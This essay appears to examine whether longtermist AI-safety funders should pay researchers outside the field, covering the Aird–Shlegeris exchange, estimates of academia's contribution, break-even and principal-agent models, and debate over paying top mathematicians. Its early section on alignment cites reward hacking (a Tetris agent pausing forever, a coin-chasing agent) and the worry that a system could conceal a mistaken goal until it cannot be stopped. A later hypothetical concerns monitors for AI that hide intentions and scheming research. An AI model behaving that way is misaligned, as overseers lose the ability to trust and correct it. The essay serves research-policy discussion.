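# Funding researchers who are not longtermists to do work that serves long-run AI safety

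## The question and where it came from

Some donors and foundations fund research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly because they want the very long-run future to go well. Most people who can do this research have other motives. They may fear for their own lives, enjoy hard problems, or need a salary and publications. Whether these funders should pay such researchers is a practical question, because researchers who do not share the funders' aim need some other way to learn which results would serve it. Michael Aird and Buck Shlegeris posed the question in roughly its present form in an online exchange in May and June 2021.

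### Longtermism, AI alignment and longtermist funders

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority. Ordinary long-range planning, such as planning for climate change, covers decades or perhaps a century. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) explain in *Essays on Longtermism* that longtermists take seriously the effects of present choices thousands or even millions of years from now. In a comment on Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguished this view from strong longtermism, which holds that protecting future generations is the single most important moral priority today.

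Longtermists pay particular attention to existential catastrophes, which Shulman and Thornley define in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* as catastrophes that destroy humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction is the clearest example. Many longtermists regard AI as the leading source of this risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if they are wrong about AI, the case for longtermism may be weaker.

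AI alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. This is difficult partly because of how developers train these systems. They write a reward function, which is a rule for scoring the system's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that it scores higher. But a system can score highly without doing what its developers intended. Shulman and Thornley mention a system that paused a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing, and another that learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When researchers moved the coin, they found that the system's goal was to go as far right as possible. Shulman and Thornley worry that a far more capable system could perform well in training while concealing a mistaken goal, then act on that goal once people can no longer stop it.

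A longtermist funder gives money mainly for its expected effect on the long-run future. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, for some years ran a longtermist team alongside a team for global health and wellbeing. Open Philanthropy said that the health team placed more weight on evidence and track record, while the longtermist team tended to work on problems where both are often limited. A funder with little evidence to go on will also find it hard to tell whether a grant has worked.

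The names of such funds are a poor guide to their funders' motives. *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today* describes how Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, split one formerly longtermist programme between a fund for "transformative AI" and a fund for global catastrophic risks. Barnes (2023), in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift*, guessed that changes of wording like these were almost entirely due to concerns about public relations.

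### Three kinds of non-longtermist researcher

A non-longtermist researcher is someone whose reasons for doing the work do not include longtermism. The term covers both people who expect AI to kill them and people who have never thought about that risk. An outside researcher is someone who made a career outside the AI safety field, whatever their moral views. The argument for paying non-longtermist researchers depends on why they would take the money, and one person can have several reasons.

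Some researchers who are not longtermists fear an AI catastrophe within their own lifetime. They share the funder's most immediate goal and often notice for themselves when a project no longer serves it, so they need the least instruction. But they might have done the same work without the grant, in which case it adds little, and their aims may differ from the funder's on questions that affect only later generations.

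Others are interested in the intellectual problem. A mathematician can find a question about alignment attractive without having any opinion on whether AI is dangerous, so the funder doesn't need to argue about risk. The funder does need to supply a question that is both interesting and useful, and should expect the mathematician to keep pursuing what is interesting even if it stops being useful. Most of the grant's value therefore depends on the choice of question.

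A grant probably changes plans most for researchers who do safety work for the pay or for their careers, because without it they would work on whatever else paid. They also have the least reason to consider anything beyond the terms of the grant. A funder that rewards them for publishing papers should expect papers, and has to write anything else it wants into the terms.

### Whether concern about existential risk needs longtermism

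How far someone who fears for the present generation can stand in for a longtermist depends on whether the two would respond differently to existential risk, which is disputed. Alexander argued that longtermism rarely makes a difference in practice. Unaligned AI might kill his readers and everyone they know, and he cited a forecast, current in 2022, that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. He thought a thoughtful person who cared only about the next hundred years would end up doing nearly everything longtermists do, with a few exceptions such as seeking tiny improvements in economic growth that compound over centuries. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took a similar position in Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He thought the risks from AI were large and neglected enough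 to deserve attention even on modest estimates of how many people they might affect.

Shulman and Thornley combined published estimates of the risk over the next century from AI (10%), engineered pandemics (3%) and nuclear war (5%), and got about a 17% chance that at least one of these kills five billion people or more. Spread evenly over time, that is about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending, even if future generations count for nothing. That analysis leaves out "pure longtermist goods", such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, because these do little for anyone now alive.

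Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, objected to an earlier version of Shulman's argument. He said donors should compare existential-risk work with the best use of their money anywhere in the world, which is a harder test than comparing it with what the United States would pay to save an American life. He then tried the comparison, counting only people alive today. If $100 million a year for 30 years removes one hundredth of a 10% risk from AI, and the world population is eight billion, the $3 billion saves eight million lives in expectation, or one life for every $375. His figures for the alternatives were $4,500 a life for global health charities and about $450 for the equivalent of a human life for animal welfare.

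AI looks cheapest on these numbers, but Lifland thought many of them were so fragile that even tenfold or hundredfold differences meant little, and he called the causes about equal. A commenter added that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk buys much more than later billions, perhaps ten to a hundred times more. If later money bought a tenth as much, Lifland's $375 would rise to $3,750, close to the figure for global health. If it bought a hundredth as much, the figure would be $37,500. Alexander replied that ordinary people do not choose causes by such calculations, and that his own longtermism was little more than the belief that extinction is worse than the billions of deaths it would involve.

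The estimates are too loose to rank the causes, and Alexander is surely right about how most people decide. But the estimates do show where longtermists and people who count only the living could stop agreeing. Both have good reason to support cheap reductions in risk, but a longtermist has reason to keep paying once the cheap ones run out. A commenter on *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* drew much the same distinction, saying that longtermism is not necessary for supporting work on catastrophic risk but affects how a body like Open Philanthropy ranks one risk against another.

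The two outlooks can also disagree about speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered only the interests of people now living. He assumed that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing. If *x* is the probability that building it kills everyone immediately, building it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or *x* is below about 97%. When Bostrom allowed for waiting while safety research advances, some delay often became worthwhile, though usually only a few years. He offered this as one perspective among several and left the interests of future generations for later work. A researcher who reasoned this way would want alignment research to succeed but might not want to wait for it. Not everyone with a personal stake agrees with Bostrom. In *Full speed ahead*,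 Haggstrom, writing at 58, discussed his chances of reaching 65 without AI killing him first, and found Bostrom's case for haste abhorrent.

MacAskill had foreseen part of this in his reply to Alexander. He was discussing how to persuade the public, but his warnings apply equally to funding. People who join because they fear for their own lives may decide that the benefits of AI outweigh a small risk and push for faster progress. If progress slows and the danger recedes, they may leave. They may also overlook the possibility that AI will obey its makers and that they will use it to entrench bad values permanently.

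That last concern has since become more prominent. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, observed that longtermists were shifting some of their attention from extinction to extreme concentrations of power. She also described a growing coalition for AI safety, many of whose members don't share longtermists' concern for the very distant future. MacAskill commented on her post that humanity would survive in most cases where AI takes power from it, so AI safety is about who guides the future. If he is right, an argument from personal survival covers less of what a longtermist cares about than Alexander supposed. The overlap is still large, since few people want to live under an AI system or a dictator, and Hutchinson thought that more people found concentrated power plausible than extinction. A longtermist funder can reasonably rely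 on researchers who fear for their own lifetimes when failing to solve a problem would harm people alive today. It should be more careful with problems whose solutions would almost entirely benefit later generations, and with grantees whose results could be used to speed up AI.

### The exchange of May and June 2021

Aird and Shlegeris both wrote within effective altruism ("EA"), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to find how their time and money can do the most good. On 14 May 2021 Aird, posting as MichaelA (2021), made ten observations in *What's wrong with the EA-aligned research pipeline?* about how the movement produced research and researchers. One was that a huge number of people outside EA had to do research projects anyway, or wanted to, and could be tackling more important questions. A commenter replied that offering a lot more money produced little more good work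 on such problems. Aird answered that people also accept such work for reasons other than money. Neither had data, but if the commenter was right, higher pay alone would attract few of the researchers who work for pay or a career.

Two weeks later, Aird's *Intervention options for improving the EA-aligned research pipeline* (2021) listed 19 possible remedies in very rough order of promise. The sixth was "increasing and/or improving research by non-EAs on high-priority topics". Aird suggested funding the work directly, founding institutes for it, offering prizes large and prestigious enough to attract leading researchers, and making respectable papers on the topics easier to publish. He also suggested describing research directions so that academics could connect them with their own disciplines. The benefits "could perhaps be huge", he wrote, because the vast majority of research talent, money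 and hours lay outside the movement. But he noted that this larger pool might be harder to influence than the smaller one inside it. He had gathered no systematic evidence on either point.

Aird then took the list to the managers of the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support other charitable work. The fund opened a public question session, *EA Infrastructure Fund ask us anything* (2021), on 4 June. Shlegeris, one of the managers, went through all 19 items. On the sixth, he thought it quite hard to get people outside the movement to do highly leveraged research of interest to those inside it, and he could think of no example offhand. He blamed a shortage of problems "well scoped and explained" enough to give to people who did not share the movement's aims. A well-scoped problem here is one that a competent researcher can work on usefully without sharing the funder's worldview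 or unstated intuitions. Elsewhere in his reply, he said that most research areas relevant to longtermism require a lot of background knowledge, and that more funding for researchers within the movement would hardly help at all.

Shlegeris called these answers quick takes, and they are weak evidence that outside researchers had done nothing useful. He set a high bar with "highly leveraged", and few funders may have tried. Aird's definition of an "EA" also hides successes, because it included anyone who identified with the community or interacted with it a lot. An academic who did valuable work and then began attending the community's meetings would no longer have counted as an outsider. Aird had pointed to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington, whose first director had been involved in the movement while many of its staff had not. Shlegeris's diagnosis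 is more useful than his failure to recall an example, because a funder can act on it by writing better problems and seeing who takes them up.

Both men spoke of "EAs", a group that overlaps with longtermists but is not identical to them. *EA Infrastructure Fund* (2021) records that the fund Shlegeris helped to manage made some grants for longtermist reasons and others for causes that longtermists tend not to favour. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* described the effective altruists it sampled as lukewarm about longtermism, though this interpretation relied mainly on two survey questions and readers disputed it. A philosopher who cares deeply about the distant future and has never met an effective altruist would be a longtermist but a "non-EA" in the sense used in the 2021 exchange.

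Shlegeris had identified one weak point in a longer process. A longtermist funder who wants a useful result from a researcher with other aims depends on all of these steps:

1. The funder decides what it wants to achieve, and which researchers could add something that the existing field lacks.
2. Someone turns that goal into a research problem with stated boundaries, methods and signs of success, which is the work of scoping.
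3. The funder picks a form of payment, such as a grant or a prize, that rewards progress on the problem as written.
4. The funder chooses among the people who apply, and judges what each would have done without the money.
5. The researchers do the work, and the funder watches for drift, the gradual movement of a project towards whatever the researcher's own field rewards.
6. Someone who understands the original goal judges the result for relevance, meaning how much it helps that goal, as well as for its quality as research.
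7. The people who build or oversee AI systems put the result to use while it still applies to the systems they have.

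## What researchers from outside the field can add

Aird's main reason for funding researchers outside effective altruism was that they make up most of the world's research talent. They may also bring methods that safety specialists lack, and may be better placed to solve problems that someone else has defined. Funding someone who would otherwise have worked on another subject may produce more new safety work, and some grantees may come to share the funder's concerns. These arguments are independent and favour different grants. A funder who wants an unfamiliar method might pay one historian, whereas a funder who wants to draw on the larger pool of talent would look for a problem that hundreds of people can attempt.

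### The size of the outside pool

In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech tried to estimate how much academics in neighbouring subjects were already contributing. He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. The specialist field was far smaller; one annual review of AI safety research that he consulted covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to effective altruism.

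Most academic work on AI has no bearing on alignment, so Leech needed a filter. He separated capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able, from short-term safety work, which makes existing systems more reliable. He then wrote the relevant share of academic AI research as:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work on capabilities, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. Leech then discounted relevant academic work by 80%, so that a unit of it counted as a fifth of a unit of specialist work.

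Suppose, using invented round numbers, that 80% of academic AI work is on capabilities and 2% on short-term safety, that 5% of the capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety, and that 10% of short-term safety work carries over to the long term. The share relevant to long-term safety is then (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1), or 0.6%. Out of 90,000 academics, that is the work of 540 people. After the 80% discount, it equals the work of 108 specialists, roughly the size of the whole specialist field at the time. Leech concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as the specialists'. He had high confidence that the contribution was notable but little confidence in the particular figures.

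His caution was justified, because small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. One commenter thought that researchers working on a relevant topic without knowing that AI might pose an existential risk might lose only 10% of their usefulness, but he would not have been very surprised if they lost 98%. At 98%, the 540 academics in the example would be worth about 11 specialists.

Shlegeris, replying to Leech a year before his exchange with Aird, gave about 30% weight to Leech being roughly right. He thought alignment probably needed focused attention, and that people trying to do something else would seldom help with its core problems. He guessed that specialists did about 70% of the work by value. That leaves 30% for academia, a little under half of what the specialists produced, so he and Leech disagree less about academia's total contribution than about the average academic's. If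 100 specialists produce 70% of the value and 90,000 academics produce the rest, the average specialist contributes about 2,100 times as much as the average academic.

Other commenters objected that the same reasoning would make almost any cause look well staffed. One said that animal welfare isn't crowded just because many academics study animals. Another argued that most mainstream AI research advances capabilities at least as much as safety, so it may not narrow the gap between them. Leech had left out some of academia's advantages, including its senior researchers, its influence on policy and its access to government money. Shlegeris doubted the value of the senior researchers, because most academic supervisors he knew of had little useful to say about long-term alignment.

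A funder chooses whom to fund and has some say in the problem they work on, so a large pool of academics is useful for the exceptional people in it, whatever the average academic is like. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* expected most academic safety research to miss the risk of extinction, but thought 0.05% of it might prove critical simply because academia is so big. This supports searching the pool carefully rather than spreading money across it. The size of the pool matters less to the extent that AI research agents can do the same work.

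### Methods and points of view that the field lacks

While answering questions about a longtermist fund he helped manage, Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, said the longtermist community was too narrow in its methods. He gave history as an example of a missing discipline, because longtermists need to understand long-run trends. He also suspected that the community's members had quite a narrow set of motives. Most were utilitarians, who judge actions by how much wellbeing they produce, but he thought the case for longtermism held under a wide range of moral theories.

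Gleave's remark only partly supports funding people who are not longtermists. He wanted people with other moral views to join the community, and a funder can help bring them in without paying anyone who remains unpersuaded by longtermism. He also warned that most disciplines are not designed for long-term questions. Historians, for example, usually study particular periods, while longtermists want trends that persist across many periods. The first researchers from a discipline therefore have to adapt its methods, and a funder should expect early grants to pay partly for that work.

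In December 2025 Celia Ford made a related complaint in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in Transformer, an online publication about AI. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field she criticised. Ford described AI safety researchers who often share funders, offices and friends, and who publish on their own forums because peer review is slow. Specialists in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, similarly complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, tended to reinvent existing methods because they did not engage with mainstream academic venues. A funder who supports such work without consulting the older field may pay for results that already exist.

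Ford also described a paper warning that research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who studied language in apes some fifty years ago. A small, close-knit group that already expects dangerous AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. An experimental psychologist from outside the field who does not expect AI systems to scheme has less reason to see scheming in an unclear result, and people who distrust the field have more reason to believe the psychologist. Outsiders may have the opposite bias, so the benefit comes from having both groups examine the same evidence.

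Some of Transformer's readers thought Ford's criticism was a few years out of date. One pointed out that organisations that train safety researchers now recruit well beyond effective altruism, and that companies, universities, start-ups and government institutes all do safety research. Another mentioned a £15 million grant round at the UK's AI Security Institute, which attracted so many good proposals that the institute could fund only half of those it wanted to.

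Some prominent specialists agree with Ford. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) cited *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a survey in which 17 experts discussed the field's mistakes and excessive insularity was among their main complaints. But the article is mostly about winning public and political support, so it does little to show that outsiders would produce better research. The reinvented interpretability methods are more useful evidence because they are an example of specific knowledge that outsiders had and specialists lacked.

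### Specialists state problems and academics solve them

A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* argued that in alignment, safety specialists have a comparative advantage in stating the right problems and making grants, while academics have one in solving problems that are well enough defined. A person has a comparative advantage in a task when they give up less than others do by spending time on it, so someone who is better than everyone else at two jobs should still concentrate on the one where their lead is greatest. The commenter compared the specialists' job to creating the ImageNet Challenge, a contest in recognising the contents of photographs, and the academics' job to producing AlexNet, the neural network that won the contest in 2012 and changed the direction of AI research.

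Industry provides some evidence for this division of labour. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 scientific problems that 26 firms had failed to solve in their own laboratories. InnoCentive, a company that runs research contests, posted the problems for the firms to a network of up to 80,000 scientists. People outside the firms solved 49 of them (29.5%), for prizes that averaged just under $30,000.

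Jeppesen and Lakhani also asked entrants to rate how far each problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from one to seven. Each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This estimate rests on 320 usable replies, only 39 of them from winners, and if distance made no difference, a result this strong would still occur by chance as often as one time in ten. The study better supports the weaker claim that outsiders can solve some of a field's problems. They often do so by applying something they already know. Almost three quarters of the winners based their entries at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed.

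These contests suited outsiders because the firms knew what would count as a solution, which safety specialists often do not. One participant in the debate about academia suspected that anyone able to simplify an alignment problem usefully might already have done the hardest part. If so, scoping problems for outsiders could take specialists more time than it saves, and the case for outside help depends heavily on how long scoping takes in practice.

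Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, also doubted the academics' half of the proposed division of labor. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability had been a well-defined problem for at least two years, yet researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. He added that companies and governments, rather than university groups, usually build things like rockets and very precise telescope mirrors. The commenter who had proposed the division replied that academics invented SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining why an AI system gave a particular answer.

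Both were right about their own examples, which involve different kinds of work. A small group can devise and publish methods like SHAP and LIME. Interpretability research on the largest models needs access to those models, a lot of computing power and a team that stays together. A longtermist funder should expect more from a university group when the problem can be studied separately and the answer fits in a paper or a proof. When a problem needs years of engineering on an unreleased model, defining it well will not make up for the university's lack of access, computing power and a stable team.

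### What the researcher would otherwise have done

An established safety researcher who loses one grant may well find another and carry on with the same project. An outside researcher would probably have returned to other work without the grant, so a larger share of the safety research it funds would not have happened otherwise. The benefit may be greater still if that other work would have been research on AI capabilities. Leech suggested that a large and credible academic field of alignment could replace some capabilities research.

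This argument assumes that the grant changes what the researcher does. Byrnes expected that a university given an endowed chair in AI safety would spend the money on whatever its professors were already doing and add "AGI safety" to its press releases. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do.) He thought a named project with a known leader was safer, since a funder can judge it on its merits. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* suggested that safety funders should usually refuse work that is likely to win an ordinary academic grant anyway.

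The best measurements of whether money redirects researchers come from biomedicine. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) described his study of competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health set aside about $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the requested topic. Both effects faded after four to five years. Myers also estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in return for taking on a project that differed by 30% from their earlier research.

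Myers's results in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) suggest that money can redirect researchers, though a small grant will mostly attract people whose current work is already close to the funder's problem. More productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may have more than offset the extra cost of changing direction. Redirecting researchers to alignment may cost much less than in laboratory fields, because alignment research often needs no laboratory, but nobody seems to have estimated the cost.

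Redirected researchers may do worse work on a new subject than on their old one. Hill, Yin and colleagues found in *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (2025) that work tends to have less impact the further it is from its author's earlier research. This held across fields, career stages and types of funding. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that even students who changed field when they started a PhD were less likely to graduate and no more likely to achieve exceptional impact.

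*Become a better you* (2021), by contrast, reports that scientists who made larger changes of direction were more likely to increase their impact. But that result compares scientists' later work with their earlier work, and the scientists chose when to move. Some may have left a subject because it was going badly, or because they had found a better idea. A grant gives people a reason to move when neither is true, so the pivot penalty is probably the better guide for a funder. It is a reason to favour problems on which researchers can keep using their existing methods, such as a proof for a mathematician or an experiment on human judgement for a psychologist.

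### Later changes of mind

A grant may also change what the researcher cares about. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* thought it useful to bring people into the field without arguing about existential risk, mainly because they would be easier to persuade of it later. A researcher who was persuaded would need less instruction and might influence students and colleagues whom the funder could never reach. Leech found that a list of AI systems exploiting flaws in their instructions, compiled by the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, helped him talk to sceptical specialists. Working closely with such failures could plausibly make grantees less sceptical.

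No one in this debate gave figures for how many funded researchers change their minds, or how many would have done so anyway. Myers's finding that effects fade gives some reason to doubt that grants produce lasting converts, although he measured what scientists published, not what they believed. Treating grants as a way to recruit people is also risky. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics had long been as suspicious of the alignment community as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A funder who hopes for conversions would do better to make only grants that would be worthwhile even if no one converted.

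### An illustrative break-even model

A simple model can show how these arguments combine. It is illustrative, and all its inputs are assumptions. It compares an insider, who already works in AI safety, with an outsider:

value per dollar = (quality × relevance × counterfactual share) ÷ (grant + scoping cost ÷ number of grantees sharing it)

Quality is how good the research is by its own field's standards, with the insider's work set at 1. Relevance runs from 0, if the result does nothing for the funder's goal, to 1, if it serves the goal fully. The counterfactual share is the fraction of the work that would not have happened without the grant. The scoping cost covers the specialists' time and is shared by every grantee who uses the resulting problem.

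Suppose the insider has a relevance of 0.8 and a counterfactual share of 0.5, receives $150,000, and needs no scoping. The value of the grant is 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or about 2.67 units of value per million dollars.

Suppose the outsider's research is twice as good, with a quality of 2, and 90% of it would not otherwise have happened. The grant is $200,000 and the scoping costs $400,000. If *r* is the outsider's relevance, the value is 2 × *r* × 0.9 = 1.8*r*. If only one grantee uses the scoping work, the total cost is $600,000 and the outsider produces 3*r* units per million dollars. Setting 3*r* equal to 2.67 gives a break-even relevance of about 0.89. The outsider's work would have to be more relevant than the insider's, which is unlikely.

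When twenty grantees share the same scoping work, each bears $20,000 of its cost. The total cost per grantee falls to $220,000, and the outsider produces about 8.18*r* units per million dollars, so the break-even relevance is 2.67 ÷ 8.18, or about 0.33.

| Grantees sharing the scoping work | Cost per grantee | Relevance at which the outsider breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600,000 | 0.89 |
| 2 | $400,000 | 0.59 |
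| 5 | $280,000 | 0.41 |
| 20 | $220,000 | 0.33 |
| No scoping cost at all | $200,000 | 0.30 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few grantees. Going from one grantee to five cuts the required relevance by more than half, while going from five to twenty lowers it by less than a tenth of a point. A funder therefore does not need a large number of researchers to use a problem, but should be wary of paying to scope one that only one researcher will use.

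Leech's discount gives a rough idea of how hard these thresholds are to meet. If academic work is 80% less useful than the insider's, and all of the loss is in relevance, the outsider's relevance is 0.16. That is too low to break even however many grantees share the cost. But Leech was discounting work that academics chose themselves, and scoping is meant to improve on that choice. With twenty grantees, scoping would have to roughly double the relevance of their work, from 0.16 to 0.33, and drift during the project would lower it again.

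The grant sizes are the only inputs a funder can look up. Nobody has measured the relevance of either group's work, or what it costs to scope an alignment problem for outsiders. The outsider's advantage in quality is also a guess, and the pivot penalty suggests that a researcher who is twice as good in their own field may not remain so in a new one. If the outsider's quality is 1 instead of 2, the break-even relevance doubles to 0.65 with twenty grantees and rises to 1.78 with one, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. The counterfactual shares matter just as much. Myers measured something close to them for biomedical grants, but no comparable figures exist for AI safety. If 0.9 of the insider's work also depended on the grant, the outsider would need a relevance of 0.59 even with twenty grantees.

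The model also assumes that the twentieth person to work on a problem adds as much as the first. That is reasonable if the problem divides into parts or benefits from several approaches. If all twenty are looking for the same proof, most of their work may be redundant once one of them finds it.

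## How a researcher's motives shape the work

A funder and a researcher can agree on a question and still want different things from the answer. During the project, the researcher makes many small choices that a contract can't list in advance, such as which AI system to test, which odd result to follow up and when to abandon a method. A researcher who shares the funder's goal can ask which option serves it. Others choose by what interests them or by the standards of their discipline, so their projects can drift away from the funder's goal.

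Suppose a funder pays a machine-learning group to find out whether a monitor can catch an AI system that hides its intentions. Such systems are hard to find, so the group trains a small model to make false statements about simple facts. The monitor does well. Reviewers ask for more datasets, and the group adds them instead of testing a model that tries to evade the monitor. By the third year, the group has a popular benchmark for detecting false statements. Every step was reasonable and nobody broke the agreement, but the funder still doesn't know whether the monitor works on a system trying to defeat it.

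The pivot penalty that Hill and colleagues measured adds to this pull. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2025), scientists who made large changes of direction also found it harder to publish. Many researchers turned to COVID-19 during the pandemic. Papers on the disease generally had a high impact because people badly wanted the information, but the impact fell sharply the further researchers had moved from their earlier work. A researcher whose career depends on citations therefore has a reason to drift back towards familiar topics, even when working on a subject widely seen as urgent.

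### A model with two kinds of effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), studies what happens when a job has several parts and an employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics fear that teachers will then drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

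Research has a similar structure. Let *t*₁ be the effort a researcher puts into publishable merit, which reviewers can judge, and *t*₂ the effort put into relevance, which the funder cannot measure. The researcher receives

pay = α × (*t*₁ + noise) + β

where β is a fixed sum and α is the reward for each unit of measured merit. The reward can include promotion and prestige as well as money. Against it the researcher sets the personal cost of effort, *C*. A simple version, with invented numbers to follow, is

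*C* = ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + *k* *t*₁*t*₂ − *b* *t*₂

Here *b* is how much the researcher cares about relevance without any reward for it, and *k* describes how the two kinds of effort interact. If *k* is positive, they compete for the same time and attention, so more work on one makes the other more costly. If *k* is negative, work on one makes the other easier. The researcher picks the efforts that make expected pay minus cost as large as possible. This gives two conditions, α = *t*₁ + *k* *t*₂ and *b* = *t*₂ + *k* *t*₁, and solving them together gives

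*t*₂ = (*b* − *k*α) ÷ (1 − *k*²)

A larger reward for merit lowers the effort on relevance when *k* is positive and raises it when *k* is negative. The table shows the effort on relevance in each case, with *b* set at 1.

| Reward for merit (α) | Efforts compete (*k* = 0.5) | Efforts are independent (*k* = 0) | Efforts help each other (*k* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
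| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 2.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.67 |

The group with the monitor is in the column where efforts compete, because every extra dataset took time from the harder test. A mathematician proving a theorem that a safety argument needs is probably in the last column, since a better proof is both more publishable and more useful. A funder who can find or write problems like the mathematician's need not worry much about a researcher's ambition.

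Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large a reward the funder should offer. In this example, rewarding merit is worthwhile only if *B*₁ exceeds *k* × *B*₂, where *B*₁ is the value to the funder of a little more merit and *B*₂ the value of a little more relevance. With *k* at 0.5, a funder who values relevance more than twice as highly as merit should not reward merit, however accurately reviewers can judge it.

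A fixed sum is then the better contract. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved this for a builder remodelling a house, where the owner can measure punctuality but not care and attention. If the job is worthless without that care, the owner should pay a flat fee, even though late completion is a nuisance. The proof assumes that builders enjoy work up to a point and will divide their time as the owner asks. Academics are a harder case because, even if a funder pays a flat grant, journals and hiring committees will go on rewarding publishable merit, so the funder controls only part of α.

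In the model, a funder has three ways round this. It can weaken the rival rewards, for example by employing researchers in posts where promotion doesn't depend on publications. It can also split the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer should give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another, which supports making safety specialists responsible for relevance while outsiders solve the problem as stated. But this works only if the tasks can be separated, and the small choices in a research project often involve both. Finally, the funder can find a researcher who wants exactly what it wants. The optimal performance reward in the model is then zero, which is the formal argument for hiring people who share the goal.

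### Whether money can buy the attention of great mathematicians

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the stronger claim that for some people no payment would work. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study AI alignment. In an online discussion about paying Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, to work on alignment, Yudkowsky said that MIRI would certainly pay Tao if he wanted to do it. But whenever Yudkowsky had asked about trying something like this, all the advisers had said that you cannot pay people at Tao's level to work on problems that don't interest them. He added that "we have already extensively verified" that this doesn't particularly work for university professors.

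For people at Tao's level, then, his evidence was the opinion of advisers he did not name. For professors, he claimed direct experience but did not say how many had received offers, how much money was involved or what went wrong. Those details matter because a professor might refuse for reasons a funder could address, such as a fee that is too small, a problem that is too vague to start on, or a laboratory full of students who depend on the old subject.

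Several people pressed him on this. One said that effective altruism had so much money, and so many members who expected dangerous AI soon, that the idea was worth testing on Tao and others like him. This commenter also thought people of that ability differed so much from even very good professors that experience with professors showed little about them. Another noted that John von Neumann, a mathematician of similar standing, had occasionally done contract work for extraordinary sums. A third asked whether Tao had turned down an offer or whether MIRI had inferred that he wasn't interested because he had never got in touch, which would have meant little, since neither MIRI nor alignment was well known.

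Nobody in the exchange reported making Tao an offer. Someone quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying he had talked to Tao about the problem and hoped the world's best scientists would one day come together to work on it. Hassabis described a conversation about priorities and did not mention a fee. The advisers may still be right, but the discussion did not test their view.

Yudkowsky's claim is also limited to problems that do not interest the person, so it is not an argument against finding a problem that does. Professors have since taken money from the Alignment Project, a research fund led by the UK's AI Security Institute, but this doesn't necessarily contradict his claim, because they may have found its problems interesting from the start.

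*Convincing All Capability Researchers* proposed a much larger experiment, offering the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, with another $100 million for a solution that alignment researchers could not refute. The post predicted that all but about 20 very highly paid people in industry would accept. They were not expected to succeed, but the hope was that their failure would persuade them and their colleagues that the problem was hard. A commenter said that, as far as they knew, funders had only paid people who already believed alignment was difficult and important, so paying the unconvinced would be new even on a small scale.

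Others thought the money would pay for researchers' time but would not make them understand the problem. One expected a thousand researchers to return with a thousand reasons why they had solved alignment, without ever having grasped what was supposed to be hard about it. Another imagined the researcher arguing that nobody can prove the proposal will fail, and the judge replying that nobody can prove it will work. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, both leading figures in alignment, had already argued this way at length over one of Christiano's proposals without settling the matter. Higher pay would not resolve such disagreements, but working on a narrower problem might.

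### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

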